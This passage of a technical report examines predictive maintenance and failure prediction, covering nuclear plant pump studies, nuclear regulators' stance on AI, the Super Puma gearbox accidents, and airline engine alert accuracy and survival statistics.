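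The results after retraining are much better but also easier to achieve. Agarwal and colleagues say only that they divided the Hope Creek data using a standard 80:20 split. If they split the hourly readings at random, leakage between neighbouring readings probably inflated the accuracy, as it did for bearings. The 966 unhealthy readings from pump A also cover only about 40 days. The only episode of fouling that the researchers describe for that pump took up most of this time, so the test may contain a single fault.

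The researchers labelled readings as unhealthy when a fault was already present, so the models detect existing faults, and the project did not predict a pump failure. Fouling is also a blockage that cleaning removes, rather than wear in the pump. The historical data did not cover shaft misalignment, so the researchers began to build a physical model of the pump and motor to generate artificial fault data. In 2021 the model simulated only a well-aligned machine.

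### Faults in a sampling machine

Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry*, studied a machine that heats nuclear material, takes a sample and cools down. A fault during sampling stops the cycle. The machine was producing six samples a month instead of the planned 15, and its existing alarms react only after a fault.

The researchers had 55 cycles from 2021 and 2022, with sensor readings every minute. They trained three kinds of model to predict whether a fault would occur within 3, 12 or 24 hours, first using only the sensor data and fault log, then again after adding knowledge from engineers and technical documents. This knowledge helped them decide which odd readings were sensor errors and changed how they defined the faults to be predicted.

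The table shows the best model, a form of boosted trees. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of faults that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Warning time | F1, sensor data and fault log | F1, with expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 56% | 90% |
| 12 hours | 32% | 91% |
| 24 hours | 12% | 93% |

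The improvement is hard to interpret because the two columns come from different prediction tasks. The machine's log contained 73 faults in 4,666 intervals of 15 minutes. After the experts' redefinition, 1,490 of 5,994 intervals contained a fault. A model that always predicts a fault would have an F1 score of about 3 percent on the first set and 40 percent on the second. The 1,490 intervals come from only 55 cycles, so they do not represent 1,490 separate failures.

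There may also be leakage. The researchers defined the new target by each fault's severity, consequence and priority, and the final data include all three as variables. A model given these values for the fault it was supposed to predict could calculate the target from them. This might explain why the F1 score rises as the warning time gets longer, when forecasts normally become less accurate. Training on the new target without these variables would settle the question, but the study does not include that test.

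The study used past records of real faults from a working machine, not simulated faults. The model was not yet in service. It predicts faults that stop a cycle, such as a stuck valve, rather than how long a part will last.

A few nuclear studies estimate remaining life. Mahamadou Saley and colleagues cite Cancemi and colleagues (2025), who combined neural networks with statistical forecasting for power plant components, and Aizpurua and colleagues (2019), who predicted the lifetime of power transformers in nuclear plants.

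### Why failures are scarce

Only four of the fault types that Agarwal and colleagues examined at Salem and Hope Creek had shut down a pump more than once in over ten years of data. Early replacement makes failures even scarcer in the data. In 2016, Salem began replacing its circulating pumps every six years, so most of their records will be censored. The new schedule also made the older data less comparable, and the researchers trained their models only on data from after the change. This left two types of fault, fouling and damage to the pump's diffuser.

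Utilities also keep their records private for security, legal and commercial reasons. Mahamadou Saley and colleagues could not name their machine's sensors, and their data are confidential, so nobody else can check the data for the possible leakage.

Even the alarms from working plants contain little information about wear. At a public meeting in May 2026, an engineer from the supplier Curtiss-Wright said that faulty instruments cause most of the alarms from the company's monitoring software, according to a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). Finding a bad sensor is useful, but it doesn't give engineers another worn part on which to test a life prediction.

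### How many failures a proof would take

Suppose a monitoring system has faced n real failures and gave enough warning of every one. Let p be its true miss rate, the probability that it fails to warn in time. If the failures are independent, the probability of a record with no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

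(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The table gives the exact limits.

| Failures, all with timely warning | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a system misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 failures without a miss. If it misses one, they need about 4,740 failures in total.

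If each of the 94 US reactors in operation when Agarwal and colleagues wrote had six circulating pumps, and each pump failed once in 50 years, the fleet would have about 11 failures a year. It would take more than 250 years to reach 3,000 failures.

In practice the limit is stricter, because the failures must be independent. If a storm fouls four pumps at once, the result is closer to one test than four. The monitoring system must also stay the same. If engineers retrain it after 200 failures, the earlier record is evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

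A plant does not always need a miss rate as low as one in 1,000. If a pump fails once in 50 years and the system misses one failure in ten, an unannounced failure occurs on average once in 500 years of running. This may be acceptable for a pump with several spares, and about 30 failures would be enough to support a miss rate of one in ten. The one-in-1,000 target matters when the prediction is the main protection against a dangerous failure.

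### Ways around the shortage

Pooling records across plants is the most direct way to get more failure data. Idaho National Laboratory has extended its work to Canada, where *Condition-Based Maintenance of a Circulating Water System* (Godbole, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of a plant with Ontario Power Generation. Federated learning could help with confidentiality, since plants would share models instead of records. The PSEG project did not test whether competing companies would agree to this, because one company owns both plants. The drop in accuracy at Hope Creek also shows that failures at one plant are not automatically evidence about another. Pooled failures lower the 3/n limit only if the parts, their surroundings and the sensors are similar enough.

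Accelerated tests produce failures faster. For cable insulation, engineers raise the temperature and calculate how much faster the material ages:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy of the ageing reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With E = 1.0 electronvolt, a cable at 120 °C ages about 600 times as fast as one at 50 °C, so 37 days in the oven represent 60 years in the plant. If E is really 0.9, a difference of 10 percent, the same test represents only about 32 years. The oven test also leaves out other causes of failure, such as moisture or damage during installation.

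Physical models reduce the amount that has to be learned from failures. For ordinary transformer paper, a standard engineering rule is that the ageing rate doubles for every 6 °C at the hottest point of the winding:

ageing rate = 2^((temperature − 98) / 6)

A transformer's insulating paper ages at its normal rate at 98 °C and four times as fast at 110 °C. Given this rule, a learned model only has to predict temperature, and its predictions can be tested every day without waiting for a transformer to fail. Paris' law is used in the same way for cracks, as in the helicopter gearbox plate. However, the daily tests do not check the ageing rule, and a transformer can also fail for reasons unrelated to its paper.

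The remaining option is to use predictions only as advice and keep the existing inspections and replacements. If a prediction misses a failure, the plant is still as well protected as before, provided that staff don't relax their own checks. Idaho National Laboratory and PSEG have moved in this direction. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* presents VIPER, software that displays maintenance recommendations, and studies how plant experts respond to it. Using predictions only as advice saves less money, because most of the savings come from cancelling scheduled work. Each cancelled task also makes the plant more dependent on the predictions.

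### The regulators' position in 2026

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. The paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

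In one of its examples, an AI system analyses records from a plant's turbine and recommends dropping some maintenance tasks. The turbine then trips more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, and the reactor's protection systems have to act more often than they should. The maintenance decision has therefore increased the risk, even though the turbine is not a safety system.

The regulators suggest using the simplest technology that will do the job and surrounding an AI component with conventional systems that limit what it can do. For example, a plant could let a life-prediction model move a pump replacement earlier by any amount but later by no more than a year. A late prediction could then keep the pump running for at most one extra year, however often the model made such errors. The regulators also note that test results can quickly become obsolete if a system keeps learning.

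The NRC has since been working out how its rules apply to AI. In an October 2024 review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, it concluded that they are generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary, one such area is software for safety-related uses, where existing guides are adequate but may need additions. An opinion piece in Fierce Network, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, objects that the NRC calls its rules sufficient while admitting that it has none written for AI. The general rules for safety-related equipment still apply to a learned model, so the title overstates the case. But those rules do not specify how much evidence a learned model needs, and the 3/n limit makes that hard to settle.

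An NRC working group has recommended writing guidance topic by topic, and the NRC gives online monitoring as an example of where to start. Two US national laboratories, Argonne and Sandia, have been trying out a safety analysis of condition monitoring based on machine learning, and they presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the programme of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. NRC (2026) outlined a graded approach to deciding how closely to examine an application, based on factors including the component's importance to safety.

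The most likely first use is in inservice testing, the periodic tests that check whether pumps and valves still work. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) described for the NRC how advanced monitoring could meet the testing requirements for safety-related components. The NRC has also published a study of a detector that learns a component's normal readings and alerts staff to unusual ones, but the study does not set a regulatory position. At the May 2026 meeting, NRC staff reported that they were preparing guidance on a new edition of the industry's testing standard. TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming that it hopes to start in 2030, plans to meet that standard by monitoring valves continuously and having engineers use the data to decide when to service them.

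None of these documents mentions an approved safety-related use of machine learning to predict a component's life or to replace a required test. The NRC's web pages from November 2026 do not list one either. Those pages now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order that the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.

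## Two helicopter accidents that gearbox monitoring did not prevent

Nuclear plants have had too few failures to show how often a monitoring system would miss one, but offshore helicopters have had two well-documented misses. On 1 April 2009, an AS332 L2 Super Puma (registration G-REDL) lost its main rotor off Scotland, killing all 16 people on board. On 29 April 2016, an EC 225 LP (LN-OJF), a more powerful version of the same helicopter, lost its rotor near Bergen, Norway, killing all 13. Both helicopters carried vibration sensors and metal-chip detectors. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) covers the UK government's investigation of the first accident. *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (Accident Investigation Board Norway, 2018) covers the second.

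### The gear that broke

The gearbox reduces the engines' speed of about 23,000 rpm to 265 rpm at the rotor. Its last two stages are epicyclic, meaning that planet gears roll between a central sun gear and a fixed outer ring. In both accidents, one of the eight planet gears in the second epicyclic stage broke. On G-REDL, a piece of the broken gear jammed against the ring and split the gearbox case, and the rotor came off about 20 seconds later.

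Each planet gear is also a bearing, and its inner surface is the track for 28 rollers. The gear therefore carries both the load on its teeth and the pressure of the rollers. The manufacturer, Eurocopter (now Airbus Helicopters), hardens the track to a depth of about 1 mm. The hardened layer is in compression, and the designers relied on this to keep surface damage from growing into the gear.

Such a track normally wears by spalling, in which small cracks form near the surface and flakes of metal come off, usually many over a long period. The helicopters' main warning system relied on magnets to catch these flakes.

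In these two gears the crack grew deeper. On LN-OJF it started from a microscopic pit in the track, spread below the surface while shedding little metal, and then turned towards the teeth. On G-REDL it started in a part of the gear that nobody recovered. Eurocopter's stress analysis after that accident showed that rollers that slide instead of rolling can drive a crack through the hardened layer, which the designers had not considered. Investigators estimated that the visible part of G-REDL's crack took 36 to 100 flying hours to grow, using marks on the fracture surface, one for each start and stop of the rotor.

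### G-REDL and the particle that engineers misidentified

G-REDL had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which the UK has required on larger passenger helicopters since 1999. Its 18 accelerometers measured vibration in the engines, gearboxes and shafts, and software reduced the signals to health indicators. Engineers had to watch any indicator above its amber threshold and immediately investigate any above its red threshold. Only 18 of the 98 indicators for the epicyclic stages had thresholds, and none of those indicators was for a bearing. Engineers saw the alerts after downloading a data card on the ground.

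The chip detector was a magnet with two contacts about 2.3 mm apart. If a flake bridged the gap for 15 seconds, HUMS recorded a warning. On this model, the detector beside the epicyclic stages had no warning light in the cockpit.

On 24 March, eight days before the accident, HUMS recorded 667 chip warnings from that detector. The ground computer stored the warnings but did not display an alert, probably because the data card was full and had not closed down properly. The next day's data produced alerts. Engineers checked the detector and found nothing. After a second download, they checked again and found one particle, 2.88 mm long and 0.8 mm wide.

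Under the maintenance manual, the engineers should have opened the epicyclic module and searched a ring of magnets inside it for more metal, but they did not. They were already discussing the warnings and an unrelated vibration trend with Eurocopter by phone and email, and Eurocopter's specialist believed that the particles came from another part of the gearbox. The engineers decided from written descriptions that the particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the instructions classed as unimportant, and they cancelled a plan to replace the gearbox.

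The particle was steel from the track of the gear that later broke. Identifying it correctly would not necessarily have grounded the helicopter, because a steel particle of that size required only close monitoring over the next 25 flying hours. The engineers checked the detectors whenever the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, for 31 flying hours, and found nothing more. The gear broke 36 flying hours after they found the particle.

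On the accident flight, the cockpit microphone picked up a change in the gearbox's sound 3 minutes and 24 seconds before the first cockpit warning, but it was too faint for the pilots to hear. HUMS recorded four more chip warnings, which the crew could not see. Seconds before the oil pressure warning, the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable.

None of the vibration indicators had crossed a threshold. When Eurocopter's designers later computed extra indicators from the raw signals, two of them had risen in the final weeks, which suggested general wear of the ring gear. The designers said they would not have recommended any maintenance on that basis.

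### LN-OJF and six clean inspections

After the first accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made operators remove the ring of magnets, which had kept debris from reaching the detectors. The EC 225 also had a cockpit light for the epicyclic chip detector, but neither the detectors nor the light gave any warning on LN-OJF.

Mechanics had installed the helicopter's gearbox in January 2016, 260 flying hours before the accident. They inspected the chip detectors six times, the last time 15 hours before the accident, and found no metal. The oil filter was clean in February. More than 150 hours of vibration data showed no abnormal trend, and this gearbox vibrated less than the fleet average. The first warning, for low oil pressure, came a quarter of a second after the engine torque began to drop. The first chip warning came two seconds after that, when the gearbox was already breaking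 up.

The gear had shed some metal, and investigators found several particles in the oil cooler. The cooler's magnetic plug was not connected to a warning light, and mechanics inspected it only at oil changes, typically every 800 flying hours or two years. In a test after G-REDL, the chip detectors caught 12 percent of the debris and the oil filter 44 percent. The test rig lacked the standard oil cooler, which in a helicopter traps the largest particles before they reach the filter.

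### Why the fault was hard to see

On both helicopters, a single accelerometer covered both epicyclic stages. Bearing vibration is weak and fades quickly with distance. The HUMS supplier's training notes warned that a sensor more than one bearing diameter away is less likely to pick up a useful signal. A planet gear also travels around the ring gear as it spins, so the path from gear to sensor keeps changing. HUMS works well on the bearings of the tail rotor drive shaft, which stay in one place and have sensors close by.

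Averaging, the usual way to remove noise, doesn't work here either. For a gear, software averages the signal over many turns of the shaft. The gear's vibration repeats at the same point in each turn, so it remains, while random noise shrinks by a factor of ten over 100 turns. Vibration from bearing rollers doesn't line up from turn to turn, so averaging would remove it too.

HUMS also measured the planet bearings only about every 45 minutes, in steady cruise. On G-REDL's last flight, the final measurement came 35 minutes before the gearbox's sound changed.

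The Accident Investigation Board Norway lists the known cases of spalling on the outer track of these planet gears, including those in a military version of the EC 225.

| Year | Hours on the gear | Spalled area (mm²) | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 859 | 26 | Chip detector |
| 2005 | 1,952 since overhaul | more than 1,000 | Chip detector |
| 2009 | 3,623 | unknown | G-REDL accident |
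| 2011 | 669 | 28 | Chip detector |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 25 | Chip warning in flight |
| 2012 | 531 | 150 | Chip warning in flight |
| 2015 | 2,017 | not listed | Overhaul |
| 2015 | 657 | 65 | Chip warning in flight |
| 2016 | 1,340 | 28 | LN-OJF accident |

Chip detectors revealed six of the nine cases in time. The gear that broke on LN-OJF had the same spalled area as the one mechanics removed in 2011, so the amount of surface damage does not show how close a gear is to breaking. Flying hours do not show this either, since they range from 531 to 3,623.

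None of these systems predicted when the gear would fail or how likely it was to survive the next flight. HUMS compared indicators with thresholds and displayed trends, and a chip detector reported only whether there was metal on it. The accidents therefore show failures of detection and interpretation rather than wrong life predictions. But a life prediction would have had to use the same signals. For G-REDL, a model based on debris increasing as the gear wore would have had data showing one particle followed by 31 hours with none, and might have indicated that the gear was in no danger.

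### Machine-learned anomaly detection

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes a method that GE Aviation developed for HUMS data and tried on in-service helicopters. The method uses a fleet's records to model each gearbox component's normal vibration across several indicators together, then flags new data that do not fit.

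Combining indicators can reveal faults that separate thresholds miss. Suppose two indicators each average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. A gearbox with readings of 11.5 and 8.5 is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on each. But the difference between the indicators averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.45, so this gearbox's difference of 3 is almost seven standard deviations from the average.

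In two trial periods, the method was better than the existing thresholds at finding both helicopter problems and faulty HUMS sensors, according to GE Aviation's report, which Jarvis and Sleight quote. It also flagged unusual vibration that had crossed no threshold. But GE Aviation could not obtain any workshop reports on gearboxes operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal in the oil. Without them, nobody can tell whether an alert came from a damaged gearbox or was a false alarm, so the trials are weak evidence of how often either occurred.

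The investigators then had GE Aviation run the method on G-REDL's data. It found no anomaly related to the gear that broke, and the readings for the second-stage planet gears and bearings were well within the fleet's normal range. The test was not entirely fair, because some of the bearing indicators were invalid: HUMS had used the wrong speed ratios for them. But a separate review of other gears of this type with spalling on the outer track found no change in vibration in any of them.

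The UK Civil Aviation Authority later applied the method to tail rotors, for which it had data on three failures. Even detecting all three would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 63 percent, by the calculation in the previous section.

Newer detectors learn their own features from the raw vibration. *A Deep Support Vector Data Description Method for Anomaly Detection in Helicopters* uses a convolutional network to map each recording to a point, encloses the normal points in a sphere, and counts anything outside it as an anomaly. The method's F1 score reached 94 percent on vibration data from Airbus. It can therefore find the kinds of anomaly in that dataset, but it would miss a crack that leaves the vibration unchanged.

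### From missed faults to a limit on prediction

The accidents support a general argument about life prediction:

1. To predict how long a particular part will last, a model needs a measurement that changes as the damage grows, early enough for someone to act on it.
2. With the sensors on the machine, some failures give no such measurement, or give it too late.
3. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of predictions on faults that do give one.
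4. High accuracy in those tests therefore says nothing about how the method will do on the other failures, or how common they are.

The first premise leaves out predictions from flying hours alone, but the table shows how far individual planet gears can be from the average.

The third premise is not always true. If researchers run a set of new bearings to failure and test the method on all of them, silent failures count against it. But many tests leave silent failures out. One bearing study excluded four of 15 bearings because their damage had no clear trend. In the UH-60 gearbox test, engineers had started the crack in the plate on purpose and knew where it was.

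Suppose a method gives timely warning of 98 percent of the failures that produce a signal. It misses 2 in 100 failures if all of them produce a signal, but about 12 in 100 if one in ten produces none. A test that includes only failures with a signal gives 98 percent in both cases.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the sensors. LN-OJF's gear shed particles that ended up in the oil cooler, so a better detector might have caught them. The limit on prediction therefore applies to a given set of sensors, and better sensors can move it.

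### Better sensors, safer gearboxes and life limits

Oil analysis can find particles too small for a chip detector. Eurocopter stopped supporting it in 1986, saying that conventional monitoring fully ensured safety. After a similar accident in Brunei in 1980, analysis of the oil samples showed that they could have given a timely warning, although that gearbox had been shedding large amounts of metal for weeks. Jarvis and Sleight recommended adding a method such as oil analysis. Later versions of HUMS can monitor each planet gear separately, but planet bearings remain difficult to monitor. Accident Investigation Board Norway found that the certification rules set no performance requirement for chip detection systems, and recommended adding one.

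In a recommendation reproduced in *Follow-up of safety recommendations*, the board says that it may not be possible to build a warning system that is efficient enough and gives enough warning. It therefore recommends a fail-safe gearbox, in which one broken gear would not bring down the helicopter. Safety would then no longer depend on detecting the crack.

Regulators had approved the AS332 L2's planet gears on a different basis, a fixed replacement time. Eurocopter had argued that a catastrophic failure would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. From 2001 to 2016, these helicopters had two such failures in about 1.3 million hours, more than 1,500 times that rate. Two accidents are too few for a precise estimate, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

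According to EASA's *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, the investigation of the first accident, involving G-REDL, did not establish the root cause of the crack because several parts were missing. Worn second-stage planet gears that workshops scrapped at overhaul between the two accidents might have provided more evidence. But as far as the Norwegian investigators could establish, Airbus Helicopters did not cut any of them open, so cracks below the surface could have gone unnoticed.

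Keeping life limits is a third safeguard, and it works without any signal from the part. This is a reason for caution about maintenance credit, which lets monitoring replace some scheduled work. But a limit prevents only failures that would happen after it. G-REDL's gear broke at 3,623 hours with a limit of 6,600, and LN-OJF's broke at 1,340 with a limit of 4,400. A limit of 500 hours would have retired every gear in the table before its damage was discovered, but EC 225 operators would have to replace the gears almost nine times as often, taking the epicyclic module apart each time.

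## Predictive maintenance in airline engine fleets

The sensors on the two Super Pumas gave almost no warning before the planet gears broke, but airlines more often have too many warnings. Their aircraft steadily transmit health data, and engineers have to decide which of the resulting alerts to believe, using records that seldom show what would have happened if nobody had acted.

### From the engine to the mechanic

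An airliner records far more data than it can send during a flight. In *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, Sindewald, Latini and Rice describe the data that Boeing's engineers work with.

| Data | What it contains | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Sensor readings at set moments of the flight | During the flight, by satellite |
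| Onboard health system on newer aircraft such as the 737 MAX | The same quantities as a full recording, with chosen parts in high resolution | During the flight |
| Full-flight recording | Typically one reading per second | One to two days after landing |
| Flight-test recording | Every quantity, some of them 100 times per second | In research, to learn how a healthy aircraft behaves |

An engine typically produces up to eight snapshots of sensor data per flight, according to *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025), a competition page from the PHM Society, the professional body for prognostics. The snapshots arrive early enough for mechanics to act before the next departure, but a short-lived fault can occur between two of them and go unrecorded.

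Engine makers, aircraft makers and repair companies all sell analysis of these data, and most public figures about the results are their own claims. In Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Predictive Engine Maintenance*, Pratt & Whitney says that it covers more than 11,000 engines for over 140 customers and now recommends actions within hours instead of weeks. Its sister company Collins Aerospace announced their joint work on full-flight data in *Pratt & Whitney to Expand EngineWise Insights+ Full-Flight Data Capability* (2022). Mwanalushi's *Pratt & Whitney's Evolving Approach To Engine Health Data* (2026) reported that Pratt & Whitney was still expanding its use of the data and that challenges remained.

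GE Aerospace, which has more than 49,000 commercial engines in service, claims in the same magazine article that it spots maintenance needs 60 percent earlier, detects 45 percent more of them, and has halved its false alerts in ten years. It does not give the starting values, so the 45 percent increase could mean detecting 29 percent of faults instead of 20 percent, or 94 percent instead of 65 percent.

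An alert often leads to an inspection. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* advertises alerts that reach the airline before the aircraft lands, so that parts and mechanics can be ready. GE Aerospace describes a case in which its Shanghai team noticed high temperatures in the casing around an engine and asked the airline to check it. The mechanics found nothing at first, but the readings stayed abnormal, and the cause turned out to be a leaking pipe.

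Alerts like this one contain no failure date. Gros, Rolland and colleagues, in *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) in the Digital Transformation Stream*, explain why Airbus uses both early-detection alerts and remaining life predictions. An early-detection model only has to recognise a pattern that precedes failure, while a remaining life prediction needs an accurate measure of how far the damage has gone, which often requires extra sensors and run-to-failure tests on a bench. Gros and colleagues think it would make no sense to attempt remaining life predictions for every part.

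Forecasts of when an engine will need a workshop visit are closer to predictions of remaining life. The repair company MTU says in the magazine article that its software uses the engine's health, the operator's costs and the supply of parts to work out the best time for a visit.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a fault is developing on 1 flight in 1,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of these faults but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy flights. Over 100,000 flights, it would catch 95 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 healthy flights.

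share of alerts that are real = 95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7 percent

If 100 of 100,000 flights have an engine fault, a detector that is right on 99 percent of both faulty and healthy flights will raise 99 real alerts and 999 false ones, so about ten out of eleven alerts are false. Catching all 100 faults would only raise the share of alerts that are real from 9.0 to 9.1 percent. Reducing false alarms would raise that share much more.

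| False alarms on healthy flights | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.005% | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Halving the false alerts, as GE Aerospace says it has done, would still leave five out of six alerts false in this example. The last row corresponds to a claim in *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which cites an airline that says more than 95 percent of its alerts are valid. If faults were as rare as in the example, the airline's detector could raise a false alarm on at most about 1 healthy flight in 20,000. The audit does not explain what the airline counts as valid.

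The rarer the fault, the larger the share of alerts that are false. If a fault affects 1 flight in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 100 alerts from the detector in the first row are correct. Dangerous faults are usually rare, so they are the hardest to monitor without many false alerts.

An alert that raises the chance of a fault from 0.1 to 8.7 percent is still useful. If each check takes two hours, mechanics work about 23 hours for every fault they find. That may be worthwhile for a fault that would shut down an engine in flight, but not for one that only delays a departure. Such an alert would never justify removing an engine without inspecting it first.

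Maintainers can also wait for a second alert on the next flight, but false alarms can repeat because a faulty sensor usually stays faulty. If half of them repeat, only 15 percent of the paired alerts are real. If false alarms on successive flights were independent, 90 percent would be real, with 90 real pairs and 10 false ones. Waiting also shortens the warning by one flight.

False alerts also damage trust. With the detector in the first row, there is a 40 percent chance that a mechanic's first ten alerts will all be false, even though the detector is working as designed. In 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that repair companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. According to GAO, when the US Navy first tried predictive maintenance on a ship, some of the algorithms were wrong and the crew did not act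 on the prompts. In a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts.

### How Boeing judges its alerts

Sindewald and colleagues track each of the thousands of alerts in Boeing's catalogue by its alert rate (alerts per flight) and its utilisation rate (alerts that airlines act on per flight). They treat an alert as poor if airlines often reject it or let it expire. They calculate precision and recall only for the worst alerts, because these measures take much more effort to work out.

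Tracking utilisation is a practical way to find alerts that annoy people, but it can't find wrong alerts that people still act on. If mechanics replace a healthy valve after every alert, the alert has perfect utilisation. Utilisation also doesn't count failures that came without an alert. Boeing says that it also checks whether the condition that triggered an alert has gone away after the repair. That is a better test, though a new valve would also clear an alert caused by a bad connector. Sindewald and colleagues publish no performance figures and leave them to future work.

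Failures of a valve that controls the air used to cool hot air drawn from the engines became a leading cause of schedule disruptions across the world's 737 MAX fleet. The supplier traced most failures to a torn seal. Boeing's first alert detected the tear from full-flight recordings, which were available only after one to two days. A second version ran on board and could warn immediately.

The supplier then redesigned the valve so that the seal rarely tears, which made the alerts obsolete on modified aircraft. Airlines now want an alert for the new valve, but its failures have no equally clear cause, and Boeing is waiting for an additional signal from the valve's motor. What the airlines learned about the old alert's accuracy does not apply to the new valve. Sindewald and colleagues warn that leaving obsolete alerts running tires operators and makes them distrust the other alerts.

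### Learning from parts that did not fail

Most airline service records are censored, but survival models can still learn from them through the likelihood described earlier. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate h per flight hour. With d failures and a total of T hours over all parts, the likelihood is

L = h^d × exp(−hT)

which is largest at h = d/T. The working parts add nothing to d, but their hours count in T.

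Suppose an airline has five valves. Two failed, at 2,000 and 5,000 hours, and mechanics removed the other three in working order at 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 hours. Dividing the total of 20,000 hours by the two failures gives an estimated average life of 10,000 hours. Leaving out the three valves that were still working, whose records are called censored, would give 3,500 hours, and counting every removal as a failure would give 4,000.

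The Kaplan-Meier method does not assume a constant failure rate. At each failure, it multiplies the estimated chance of survival by the share of parts still under observation that did not fail. One of five valves failed at 2,000 hours, and one of the two still under observation failed at 5,000, so the estimated chance of lasting beyond 5,000 hours is 4/5 × 1/2 = 40 percent.

Neural networks can also learn from parts that were removed before they failed. *Data-Driven Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft Components Through Sparse Event Logs* compares a survival network called DeepHit with a classifier on the sparse records typical of airlines. DeepHit divides the future into intervals and gives each a probability of failure. If it gives four intervals 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent and the part fails in the third, the training penalty is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. If mechanics instead remove the part in working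 order after the second interval, the penalty is −ln(0.3 + 0.4) = 0.36, because it depends on the total probability the network gave to failure in the later intervals.

A censored record can also show that a prediction was too early, but only a failure can show that it was too late. If a model predicts that a part will last 50 more flights and mechanics remove it after 80, still working, the prediction was at least 30 flights too early. If they remove it after 20, still working, there is no way to tell from the record whether the prediction was early or late.

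### When acting on an alert removes the evidence

These calculations go wrong when mechanics remove the parts that look worst, and an alert makes them do exactly that.

Suppose a detector raises alerts on 80 of a fleet's valves. The airline replaces 75 of them, but has no spares for the other five, which fail. Another 20 valves fail without an alert, so the airline's log shows 25 failures, only five of which followed an alert. The airline can't tell from this log whether the 75 replaced valves were about to fail. If all of them were, the detector caught 80 of 100 faults. If all of them were healthy, it caught 5 of 25, or 20 percent.

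Retraining the detector on this log could make it worse. Only five of the 80 valves with the warning pattern failed, so a model that doesn't account for why valves were removed would learn that the pattern is fairly harmless.

Dismantling the removed parts narrows the range. Boeing says it does this with some components whose test readings have risen. If the workshop found torn seals in 60 of the 75 valves, the detector would have caught 65 of 85 known faults, or 76 percent. But the workshop cannot tell from a torn seal how long the valve would have lasted.

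Statisticians can also weight the records. The airline left 5 of the 80 suspect valves in service, so each of the five counts as 16. All five failed, which suggests that all 80 would have failed and that the detector caught 80 of 100 faults. This method works only if the airline left the five in service for a reason unrelated to their condition, such as the missing spares. Five valves is also a very small sample, and by the calculation used for nuclear plants, as many as 45 percent of the alerts could still have been false. The method cannot be used if an airline acts on every alert, because no suspect valves stay in service.

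The remaining option is to run the detector for a while without acting on its alerts, then compare them with what happens. Airlines can do this with a valve whose failure delays a flight, but not with a part whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

### The 2025 challenge was another simulation

The PHM Society's 2025 competition used data from a simulation of an engine called AGTF30, according to *Maintenance Service Events Prediction Modeling of Aircraft Gas Turbine Engines*, the paper by Pankaj, Joshi and colleagues on the entry from the software company MathWorks. The competition could be mistaken for a rare public test on real engines, because its page refers to commercial jet engines and MathWorks' *Winning a predictive maintenance data challenge with engineering expertise* (2025) calls it a real-world challenge.

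Unlike NASA's older simulated engines, these undergo maintenance. Entrants had to predict the number of flights until the next compressor wash, the next workshop visit for the compressor and the next for the high-pressure turbine. The training data covered four engines with 20,000 flights each. Washing restored part of the compressor's health, and each successive workshop visit restored less. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (2026) considers the wear more accurate than in the older data, but criticises the small number of examples and the fixed wear rates.

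The score corrects a weakness of the NASA score, which ignores how much life is left:

penalty = k × w × error² / (1 + 0.01 × actual life)

Here w is 2 for a late prediction and 1 for an early one, and k is a scaling factor for each kind of event. The penalty for a prediction 100 flights late is 5.5 times as large when 100 flights remain as when 1,000 remain.

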